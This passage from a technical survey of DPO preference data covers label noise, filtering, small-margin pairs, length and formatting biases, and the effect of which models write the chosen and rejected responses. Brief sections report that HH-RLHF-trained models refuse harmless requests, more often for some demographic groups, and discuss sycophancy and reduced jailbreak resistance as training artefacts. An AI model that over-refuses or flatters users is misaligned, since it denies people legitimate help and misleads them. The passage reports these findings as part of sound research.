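FsfairX had probably trained on many of the labels it was used to check, because its training data included UltraFeedback and the Tulu mix contains UltraFeedback pairs. Its errors are therefore probably not independent of the errors in the labels. This overlap should push agreement up, which makes the remaining disagreement a little more worrying.

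Djuhera and colleagues rescored the Tulu mix and orpo-dpo-mix-40k with a second reward model, from the Skywork family. The gaps between chosen and rejected scores had a similar distribution, though the Skywork model produced more extreme values in both directions. This shows that FsfairX isn't an outlier, but not that both models score the rejected response higher in the same pairs. Two unreliable models can each contradict a quarter of the labels, with most of the contradictions falling on different pairs.

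People also disagree about such pairs. Djuhera and colleagues cite human agreement of 59 to 68% for UltraFeedback and describe this as close to their own figure. Taken at face value, these numbers mean FsfairX accepted UltraFeedback's labels more often than people did. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers 63% of the time, which is in the same range. So agreement of 70 to 80% is roughly what a decent judge would reach on data of this kind.

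Near ties account for part of the disagreement. Some UltraFeedback pairs have identical scores for both responses, so their order is arbitrary. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that about half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs have ratings less than one point apart, and 7,387 less than half a point apart. If those 7,387 pairs were ordered at random, they alone would cause about 6 percentage points of disagreement.

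Training results give a stronger reason to take the disagreements seriously. Djuhera and colleagues removed every pair where FsfairX's ranking disagreed with the label, then reran DPO with the same settings. The table gives average scores over their 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Llama 8B, all pairs | Llama 8B, filtered | Qwen 7B, all pairs | Qwen 7B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mix | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
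| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| orpo-dpo-mix-40k | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten averages rose, even though the models trained on fewer pairs. Any one of these gains could be due to the random seed, but it is unlikely that all ten are, so the removed pairs were harmful on the whole. The results don't show whether those pairs were mislabelled or merely tied, because removing either kind could help. Djuhera and colleagues did not try reversing the flagged pairs instead of deleting them, which would help distinguish the two explanations because reversal corrects wrong labels but does not resolve ties.

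### How wrong labels limit accuracy

Wrong labels also distort the measurement of a trained model. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels on the evaluation pairs is wrong at random, and the model orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly. Its measured ranking accuracy will be

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, so a true 10-point gap between models shrinks to 6 points. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* matches the labels on 74% of its evaluation pairs. Without an estimate of the label noise, that accuracy could mean either that the model is very good and the labels are noisy, or that the model is mediocre and the labels are clean.

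Random label errors limit how confident a model should become during training. If one type of response is always better but 20% of the labels point the other way, the DPO loss is lowest when the model gives the better response a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.4. A model can also reduce its training loss by memorising individual errors, and DPO's weighting encourages this. Once the model has learned the general pattern, it appears to order the mislabelled pairs wrongly, so DPO gives them more weight. A mislabelled pair with a margin of −2 gets a weight of 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 given to a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 2.

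### How UltraMix was filtered and repaired

UltraMix is the set of 190,000 pairs that Djuhera and colleagues selected from the five datasets. They first kept a pair only if its prompt was good or excellent and harder than very easy, and if FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Within each dataset, they then dropped the quarter of pairs whose chosen responses had the lowest rewards. For Code-Preference-Pairs, they kept only the top fifth so that code wouldn't dominate the mixture. Finally, they removed repeated prompts, because the Tulu mix overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback. About 170,000 pairs remained.

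The table shows the Llama model's scores after DPO on this mixture and its two successors. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check, MATH consists of competition problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Mixture | Pairs | Average | HumanEval | IFEval | MATH | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mix | 272,898 | 53.96 | 67.24 | 80.35 | 22.66 | 56.78 |
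| First version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 65.61 | 79.38 | 21.22 | 61.45 |
| Second version | 187,000 | 55.36 | 68.06 | 80.19 | 22.03 | 63.85 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 69.05 | 81.13 | 23.56 | 63.32 |

The first version scored lower on code, instruction-following and mathematics, but the average didn't show this because of a large gain on TruthfulQA. Djuhera and colleagues traced the lower scores to the mix of task categories. Filtering had cut the share of information-seeking tasks from 38% in the Tulu mix to 31%, and that of reasoning tasks from 9% to 6%. They therefore added 17,000 pairs to make the second version. For the final version, they added another 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs that had highly scored responses but prompts of only average quality.

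It is less clear which pairs caused the recovery. The paper's main text describes the 17,000 pairs as mathematics and code, while an appendix describes them as high-reward pairs from all five datasets. The combined share of mathematics and code stayed at 40%, which fits the appendix better, since it would have risen to about 46% if all 17,000 pairs had come from those two categories. UltraFeedback's contribution also shrank, from about 25,500 pairs (15% of the first version) to 8,400 (4% of the last), perhaps because a new round of deduplication kept the Tulu copies. The final gain of 0.7 points therefore can't be attributed to the 3,000 added pairs alone.

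The tests of individual filters are also hard to reconcile. About 81% of UltraMix comes from the Tulu mix, and removing the misordered pairs from the Tulu mix raises Llama's average to 54.94, nearly half of the gain from UltraMix. Yet when Djuhera and colleagues built a version of UltraMix with only that filter, the average was 51.74, below the unfiltered Tulu mix. This version scored 59.05 on HumanEval, although the filtered Tulu mix and the filtered code pairs each scored above 68 on their own. Djuhera and colleagues don't explain the drop. A version with every step except this filter averaged 52.86. They conclude that the filters work only in combination, which may be true, but an undetected difference between the runs could also explain the results.

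Another problem with the headline result is that Djuhera and colleagues saw which benchmarks had suffered, added pairs to help with them, and then reported the improvement on the same benchmarks. Six other models also improved, but they were tested on the same 14 benchmarks. Testing the models on tasks that didn't influence the choice of pairs would show how much of the gain is general.

### Pairs with a small margin

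A narrow gap between two scores is another possible sign of a doubtful label. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the gap between their ratings in the dataset, drew 5,000 pairs from each group, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each sample. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Win rates were higher for groups with wider gaps. Training on narrow-gap pairs was slower and produced lower ranking accuracy and smaller margins. They suspect likelihood displacement, since two nearly identical responses give DPO little difference to learn from.

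They still use these pairs, however. Their method runs DPO on the pairs in order, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and stops where the gap falls below half a point. It then applies SFT to the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. When the gap is narrow, it may be unclear which response is better, but both may still be good enough to imitate. (They call the method MixDPO, but it is unrelated to the *MixDPO* that lets preference strength vary.)

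On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised the Llama model's win rate, adjusted for response length, from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4%. The unadjusted win rate rose much more, from 16.8% to 36.7%, which suggests that longer responses account for much of the apparent gain. On Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding prompts, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. When Pang and colleagues raised the gap below which they used SFT from half a point to one point, the adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 6.5%, worse than plain DPO.

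Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend almost the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They run DPO only on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, where the gap is the margin in implicit reward, computed with an existing DPO-trained model and its reference model.

Qi and colleagues reason from the DPO gradient, which gives more weight to pairs with small margins. But that weight depends on the model in training, and they calculate the margin with a different model. At the first training step every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. The argument holds only if pairs that are hard for one model are also hard for another. Some indirect evidence supports this. When they selected data with three different pairs of models, explicit reward models trained on the selected data scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench.

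They then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest 10% by implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 |

Training on the selected pairs matched or beat training on the full dataset, apart from a negligible loss on UltraFeedback. However, a random tenth of the data came within 1.3 points of the full dataset everywhere and beat it on Skywork. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using less data, and careful selection adds about one point. The argument for selection is weaker for explicit reward models, where the full dataset gave a higher overall RewardBench score in three of the four cases. On Skywork, using the selected tenth instead of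 the full dataset lowered reasoning accuracy from 83.5% to 61.4%.

The two papers disagree on whether pairs with a small gap are good training data for DPO, although both tested UltraFeedback with 8-billion-parameter Llama models. This may be because one measures the gap in GPT-4's ratings and the other in the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model. If GPT-4 rates two responses almost equally, there is little basis for the label. But a DPO-trained model may give two responses similar implicit rewards because it has not learned to tell them apart, even if the label is correct. Ranking the same pairs by both gaps and training on those ranked differently would test this explanation.

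Qi and colleagues' method also conflicts with the filter used for UltraMix. They rank pairs by signed margin, so the pairs that the selecting model orders the wrong way round come first. For UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues delete pairs on nearly the same grounds, though they use an explicit reward model. The SHP results are weak evidence that the most extreme pairs do harm. A reward model trained on the lowest 5% scored 62.8% on RewardBench, against 70.6% for the lowest 10%. The smaller set still had about 19,000 pairs, so lack of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although only a comparison with a random 5% could rule that out. Until someone runs these comparisons, it seems sensible to set aside the misordered pairs first and look for hard but useful examples among the rest.

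### Length, style and agreement with the user

Even when every label is correct, a model can learn to write longer responses instead of better ones if the better response in each pair is usually also the longer one. Re-scoring the pairs with a reward model won't necessarily reveal this, because the reward model may have learned the same preference for length from similar data.

Chosen responses can be shorter on average than rejected ones. In the Skywork preference data, Qi and colleagues found that chosen responses average 2,057 tokens and rejected ones 2,337, so the chosen ones are 12% shorter. A developer who assumed that preference data always favours longer responses would correct for the wrong bias. A few very long responses could produce this difference in averages, so the share of pairs in which the longer response is chosen is a better measure. If that share is 65%, a rule that always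 picks the longer response predicts the label 65% of the time, and a trained model with a ranking accuracy of 68% may have learned little else.

The same count works for formatting features, such as a bulleted list, a heading or an opening apology. Among pairs in which only one response has the feature, it measures how often that response was chosen. If the feature had no relation to the labels, the result would be near 50%. For comments in Code-Preference-Pairs, it would be far from 50%. The dataset's stated purpose is to teach a model to find bugs, but Djuhera and colleagues report that the two programs in a pair are often functionally identical and differ only in whether they have comments, so those pairs teach nothing about bugs.

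A feature that predicts the label isn't always a flaw, because an explanation may be longer simply because it is complete. Editing the responses helps to separate the effect of length from that of completeness. If a judge still prefers the chosen response after someone has cut it to the length of the rejected one, length was not the reason for the preference.

Agreement with the user, often called sycophancy, is harder to count because it depends on what the user believes. Djuhera and colleagues' annotations have no category for it. HH-RLHF is worth checking because the crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages and may have favoured those that agreed with them. One test is to reverse the opinion stated in a prompt and ask a judge to compare the same two responses again. On a factual question, the preference should not change. If it switches to whichever response agrees with the user,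 the judge is rewarding agreement, and labels from the same judge probably favour it too.

Labels meant to discourage harm can also reward refusal. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited HH-RLHF through an exploratory analysis and a human evaluation, and found that the dataset had quality problems and did not conceptualise harmlessness adequately. Models trained on variations of the dataset showed exaggerated safety behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, and did so more for some demographic groups than for others. The models may have learned to refuse when certain groups were mentioned rather than when a request was harmful.

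The two halves of HH-RLHF also differ because of how Anthropic collected the data. Each conversation continued from the response the crowdworker picked, so helpfulness conversations tend to improve as they go on and harmlessness conversations tend to get worse. Bai and colleagues warn that this creates subtle problems for training, so the halves are worth auditing separately.

### A short checking procedure

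For a project with one or two processors, the following order finds the cheapest problems first.

1. Count identical responses, tied scores and repeated prompts. If ties make up 10% of the pairs, delete them before doing anything else.
2. Have two people each judge the same 200 random pairs, with the labels hidden, the order of the responses shuffled and ties allowed. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 75% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The rate at which the two people agree with each other shows how much agreement with the labels one can expect.
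3. Predict the labels from length alone, then from each formatting feature. Keep these figures as baselines for the trained model's ranking accuracy.
4. Score every pair with two reward models that did not train on the dataset. Read 100 of the pairs that both order against the label, and sort them into wrong labels, near ties and mistakes by the reward models.
5. Train a small model on all the pairs, on the pairs left after removing those that both reward models dispute, and on a random subset of the same size as the filtered one. Use at least three seeds for each. Djuhera and colleagues needed about 3 processor-hours to train the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the whole Tulu mix, so all nine runs would take little more than a day on a single A100.

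## Building the chosen and rejected responses

A developer who isn't satisfied with the pairs in an existing dataset can keep the prompts and generate new responses. The developer then has to decide how good the chosen response should be, how much worse the rejected one should be, and which model should write each. Tulu 3 got its chosen responses from the strongest models available. Several experiments suggest that this is often unnecessary, although they disagree about what matters instead.

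### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can improve by training on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, as long as there is a difference in quality (the "delta") between them. They first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, once with SFT on the chosen responses alone and once with DPO on the pairs, and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

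| Model | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the chosen responses made both models worse, as expected from imitating weaker responses. DPO with the same chosen responses produced a small gain. For the 3B model, the gain came mainly from MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, while instruction-following and code scores fell slightly.

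In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced "quality" with the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
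| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

After DPO training on pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two, a model that had averaged 5.9 headings turned nearly every word into a heading. If DPO treated the chosen response as a target, the count would have fallen towards 3. These pairs show that more headings are better, but not how many are enough, and the model evidently learned only to add more. Reversing the same pairs lowered the count, and pairs with equal counts left it almost unchanged, so the ranking of the two responses caused the effect.

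The size of the jump needs some caution because SFT on nine headings also overshot, to 24.6. A model may tend to keep adding headings once a response has a few. A response with 81 headings is also terrible. The property that lets a model improve on its training data also lets it go far past what anyone wanted, at least when the pairs differ in one simple feature.

A third test used ordinary answers. It used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to 50,000 prompts over those of the 3B Llama model, so no training response was better than what the 8B model could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4 gain could easily be noise, though the drop with reversed pairs makes it a little more convincing.

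### An 8B model trained on answers from smaller models

The larger experiment starts from the Tulu 3 recipe, in which models of up to 72 billion parameters answered about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, but used one small model to write every chosen response and the next smaller model in the same family to write every rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so no judge compared the responses. Generating the data took about 6% of the original compute when a 3B model wrote the chosen responses.

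The starting model averages 57.2 over eleven benchmarks.

| Chosen over rejected | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3 mix | many models, mostly far stronger | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the Tulu 3 mix on average, but Qwen 3B is stronger than the model in training on some tasks and weaker on others. It scores 63.1 on MATH, against 31.2 for the model in training, so the trained model's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a model that is better at maths. The gain on instruction-following is harder to explain that way, because Qwen 3B scores only 64.0 on IFEval, yet training on its responses raised the 8B model from 71.3 to 78.6. The 1.5B model's responses provide a cleaner test. That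 model scores about ten points below the model in training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, yet the trained model's score still rose from 76.0 to 79.8. So a model can learn from weaker responses on real tasks, but part of the match with Tulu 3 probably comes from subjects in which Qwen 3B was stronger than the model in training.

Geng and colleagues also changed parts of the recipe one at a time. When GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. DPO on its labels gave an average of 62.9 instead of 63.4, so paying for a judge didn't improve the results here. Djuhera and colleagues took the cheaper precaution of dropping misordered pairs. The recipe raised the average of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own preference data. SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, reached 62.4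 on the Qwen pairs, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact loss.

Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be by building 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The larger model's answer was always the chosen one. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance rose with the average gap in scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on 72B answers over 32B or 14B answers made the model worse than it was before training, and both runs showed likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than the model's own.

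The quality of the chosen responses mattered less for DPO than for SFT. SFT helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and helped more the stronger that model was. With DPO, the gains flattened once the chosen responses were about as good as the trained model's own. DPO with the 3B model's responses beat SFT with the 72B model's. However, the starting model had already been through SFT on strong responses, so it perhaps had little left to gain from more SFT.

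Geng and colleagues read through the best dataset and found pairs where the 3B model was right and the 1.5B model wrong, where the 3B model gave more detail, and where it reasoned step by step while the 1.5B model gave only an answer. Some differences are less useful. The 0.5B model's responses average 1,318 tokens, against 777 for the 1.5B model's, probably because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. An 8B model has little to learn from a contrast with that kind of repetition. This may be one reason the 1.5B-over-0.5B dataset did worse than expected from its gap, although Geng and colleagues attribute the result to the weakness of the 1.5B model.

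### Why a gap between weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a very simple classifier. Each model is a vector with as many dimensions as the data, and so is the true rule. They assume the data spread evenly in all directions, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true rule's.

1. Two teachers label each example. Training makes the better teacher's label more probable for the student and the weaker teacher's label less probable. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements.
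2. Averaged over the data, the student moves in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's, with both arrows scaled to the same length.
3. Write $\alpha$ for the cosine of the angle between a model and the truth. The part of the movement that points towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however bad both are.
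4. The rest of the movement consists of the teachers' errors. These do harm only if they point the same way as the student's own errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so this rarely happens.

With $\alpha_0$ for the student, training helps at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \times (\text{overlap between the student's errors and the teachers' difference})$$

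If a student is right 80% of the time and two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The left-hand side is then 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

The left-hand side shrinks as the student gets better, so strong students have less to gain. Training also has to stop before the student moves too far in this direction and picks up the teachers' errors as well.

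The proof is weak in assuming that errors are unrelated, because language models learn from overlapping web text and share many misconceptions. Errors the two teachers share cancel in step 2, which is a reason to take both from one model family. But if the better teacher is more prone than the weaker one to a mistake the student also makes, training can reinforce that mistake. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model and no weighting of pairs, so it shows how the effect could arise but doesn't establish that it arises this way in a language model.

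### Chosen quality or contrast

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and the quality of the rejected ones matters little. Changing the quality of the rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones fixed had very little effect on performance, but improving the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones fixed consistently helped. Raising the quality of both also helped when the quality gap between them stayed the same.

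They support this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. Suppose the chosen responses are draws from a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones are independent draws from $\pi_r$. Then the best model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_r$ cancel, leaving $\pi_c$, so the trained model writes exactly like the source of the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve.

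That limit applies only to the special case, though. Suppose every response is either good or bad. The reference model writes good responses 80% of the time, the source of the chosen responses does so 60% of the time, and the source of the rejected ones 40%. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the model's rate towards 60%. With beta at 1, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of 4 to 1 by (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) = 2.25, giving 9 to 1, or 90% good. With beta at 0.1, the factor is 2.25 to the tenth power, which is over 3,000. No real training run reaches that optimum, but the formula allows a model to improve by training on responses from two sources that are both worse than itself.

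Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. This would hold for a model that stored a separate probability for every response. But a neural network's parameters affect all its responses at once, so training can also raise the probability of responses that are missing from the data. The heading experiment shows this, since no training response had close to 81 headings.

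A quality threshold may reconcile the experiments. On Geng and colleagues' account, the chosen responses must be roughly as good as the trained model's own, and beyond that point the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters until it reaches about half a point. Changing the rejected responses would then have little effect if the gap was already wide enough. Improving the chosen responses while the rejected ones stay fixed also widens the gap, so both accounts predict a gain. The threshold explains the gain that Pan and colleagues found with a constant gap only if the weaker chosen responses were below the trained model's level. If they were already above it, Geng and colleagues' results predict a plateau. The threshold is therefore plausible but not established. Someone could test it by holding the gap at, say, 0.6 points and moving the chosen responses from well below the trained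 model's level to well above it.

### Which model should write the rejected responses

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the claim that rejected responses matter little. They held the chosen responses fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to program, first with SFT on about 76,000 solutions by GPT-4o, then with DPO on 24,248 other problems. In every DPO pair, the chosen response was a GPT-4o program that passed its tests, and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one.

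Researchers often take the rejected responses from the student itself, so that it learns from its own mistakes. Cai and colleagues compared this with taking them from smaller Qwen models. The table gives the percentage of programs that pass, with four randomly sampled attempts at each of 5,000 new problems.

| Student | After SFT | More SFT on the chosen responses | DPO, student's own failures | DPO, smaller models' failures |
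|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 57.4 to 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 61.6 to 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 64.7 to 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 66.7 to 67.5 |

DPO on failures from any smaller model worked better than DPO on the student's own failures, which for the 7B and 14B students was worse than no DPO. Failures sampled from the student before SFT worked better than its later failures in most cases, but worse than those from any smaller model. Sampling from smaller models was also faster. Sampling eight candidates per problem took 0.64 hours on an H100 with the 3B model and 2.37 hours with the 14B model.

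The advantage depends on whether the student samples its tokens or always picks the most probable one (greedy decoding). With greedy decoding, the 72B student scores 68.0% after training on its own failures and 68.1 to 68.6% after training on the smaller models' failures. The 14B student's greedy score even rises with its own failures, from 61.7% to 63.3%. Training against a student's own programs therefore seems to harm its random samples more than its greedy output.

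To confirm that the source of the rejected responses was responsible, Cai and colleagues mixed responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with those from the original 14B model, choosing the source for each problem at random. The 14B student's score rose steadily as more of the rejected responses came from the small model.

| Share of rejected responses from the 1B model | Programs that pass |
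|---|---|
| 0% | 59.73 |
| 25% | 61.58 |
| 50% | 62.04 |
| 75% | 62.67 |
| 100% | 63.28 |

Replacing the first quarter of the self-generated failures produced half of the gain. A developer who already has a set of such failures can therefore get much of the benefit by replacing only some of them.

A student's own responses probably add little when used as the rejected ones, because a model's probabilities must sum to one. On average over the model's own random samples, the changes that would make each sample less probable therefore cancel out. At the first training step, only the chosen responses have an effect, as in SFT. Pan and colleagues draw the same conclusion for training that keeps the chosen responses fixed and repeatedly samples new rejected ones from the model. The argument doesn't apply exactly here, because Cai and colleagues used only samples that failed a test, and it doesn't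 explain why the result was worse than SFT.

One possible example is the task of returning the largest number in a list. A weak model's program returns the smallest number. A stronger model's program returns the largest but never anything below zero, so it fails only when every number is negative. Training the student to prefer the correct program over the weak model's teaches it to pick the largest number. If the stronger model's program is the rejected response instead, both responses pick the largest number, so their effects cancel on that point and the student learns only the correction about zero.

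Cai and colleagues ran control experiments that complicate this account. They replaced the rejected programs with gibberish of the same length, wrong programs written for other problems, or those same wrong programs with their tokens shuffled.

| Rejected responses | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more SFT) | 56.30 | 60.89 | 64.50 | 65.00 |
| Gibberish | 57.37 | 60.92 | 64.52 | 65.24 |
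| Other problems' programs, shuffled | 57.90 | 61.65 | 65.20 | 65.69 |
| Other problems' programs | 58.65 | 61.97 | 65.25 | 66.36 |
| Wrong programs for the same problem | 58.53 | 62.63 | 65.53 | 67.53 |

Gibberish added almost nothing for any student except the 7B one, so contrast with arbitrary bad text is not enough. But shuffled code beat gibberish at all four sizes, even though it doesn't run and belongs to a different problem. Each of these differences is under a point and could be chance on its own, but chance is less likely to explain all four. Some of the benefit thus comes from the vocabulary of the weak programs rather than their specific mistakes. Using programs that didn't match the problem removed about half of the advantage over gibberish for the 72B student and none of it for the 7B student.

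Cai and colleagues' general explanation is that a good rejected response resembles the task but is improbable under the reference model. Within each source, they selected either the less probable or the more probable of eight failed attempts, matched for length and share of tests passed. The less probable attempts gave better results for all five sources. When the 1.5B model was the source, the 14B student reached 63.14% with the less probable attempts and 61.88% with the more probable ones.

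Probability can't be the whole explanation. The 14B model's least probable failures had the same average log-probability per token (−0.363) as a random selection of the 3B model's failures. The student scored 59.9% with the first set and 62.9% with the second, so something else about the 3B model's programs accounts for the difference.

The mathematics results show the same pattern, but less consistently. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 14B student scored 80.9% with its own failures, 82.1% with more SFT, and 82.0 to 83.2% with failures from smaller Qwen models. The experiments cover only code and mathematics, where a program can confirm that the rejected answer is wrong, and the chosen answers came from a much stronger model. Neither is true of ordinary chat. The smallest student had 7 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show whether a 1B model would benefit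 from a 0.5B model's failures.

### The model's own responses or other models'

In the examples so far, the chosen and rejected responses had different authors. With on-policy data, the model being trained writes both, and a judge picks the better one. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this with using off-policy responses from UltraFeedback, on five models. PairRM, a model that picks the better of two responses, labelled both kinds of pair. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO.

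| Model | Before | UltraFeedback responses | Own responses | How often PairRM prefers the model's own responses to UltraFeedback's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

Only the strongest model did better with its own responses, while the two small models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, did slightly worse. These differences are uncertain, because with 805 prompts a 5% win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

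After one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr scored 20.8%. A second round on its own responses raised this to 33.3%, while a second round on UltraFeedback's responses raised it only to 23.8%. When both rounds used Zephyr's own responses, it reached only 19.2%. Sun and colleagues therefore divide training into two stages. A model first needs varied responses to learn what the judge rewards. Once it can produce good responses itself, it gains more from high-quality ones.

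They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised the win rate only to 13.5%, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did. In the second round, they raised it to 29.3%. Llama's responses were off-policy in both rounds, so whether the data was on-policy can't explain the difference between them. The lower variety seems to explain the weak first-round result, although Llama's and UltraFeedback's responses also differ in other ways.

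The last column of the table shows Sun and colleagues' test for telling the stages apart. For each prompt, a judge compares each of two responses from the model with each of two from the dataset. If the model's own responses win more than half of these comparisons, the rule is to train on them. This rule picked the better source for all five models in the first round. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, which won 58% of comparisons even though UltraFeedback's responses still made better training data. The rule depends only on which responses the judge prefers, so much of this result may show only that it helps to train on better responses, whatever the stage. That would agree with Pan and colleagues, but it wouldn't explain why Llama's good responses did so little for Zephyr in the first round.

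### Pairs from several models in safety training

Using different models for the two responses has a drawback that may not show up on general benchmarks. Cai and colleagues cite *More is Less* (2025) for the finding that pairs drawn from several models can lead to superficial shortcuts in safety training. For example, if one model wrote all the refusals and another wrote all the harmful answers, a student can reduce its loss by favouring the first model's opening phrases and layout, without learning which requests are dangerous. A developer can check for this by training a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses with the prompts hidden. If the classifier is right almost every time, the student can also tell them apart without using the prompts.

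Geng and colleagues always use different models for the chosen and rejected responses, and their safety results are mixed. Before DPO, their 8B model averaged 90.1 on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Training on the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered this to 74.7, while refusal of openly unsafe requests stayed at about 96. The same trained model had the best average on the eleven general benchmarks. The safety results could mean that it learned only what a refusal looks like, but there are other explanations. Training on the Tulu 3 mix, which draws on many source models, also lowered jailbreak resistance, to 79.1.

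Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one (57.6 against 71.1), so the larger model's responses were the wrong ones to prefer on this trait. That can't be the full explanation, because the 3B Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the 1B one, and training on their pairs still lowered the student's score to 82.0. Geng and colleagues also suspect that the Tulu 3 prompts, which all of these datasets share, contributed to the drop.

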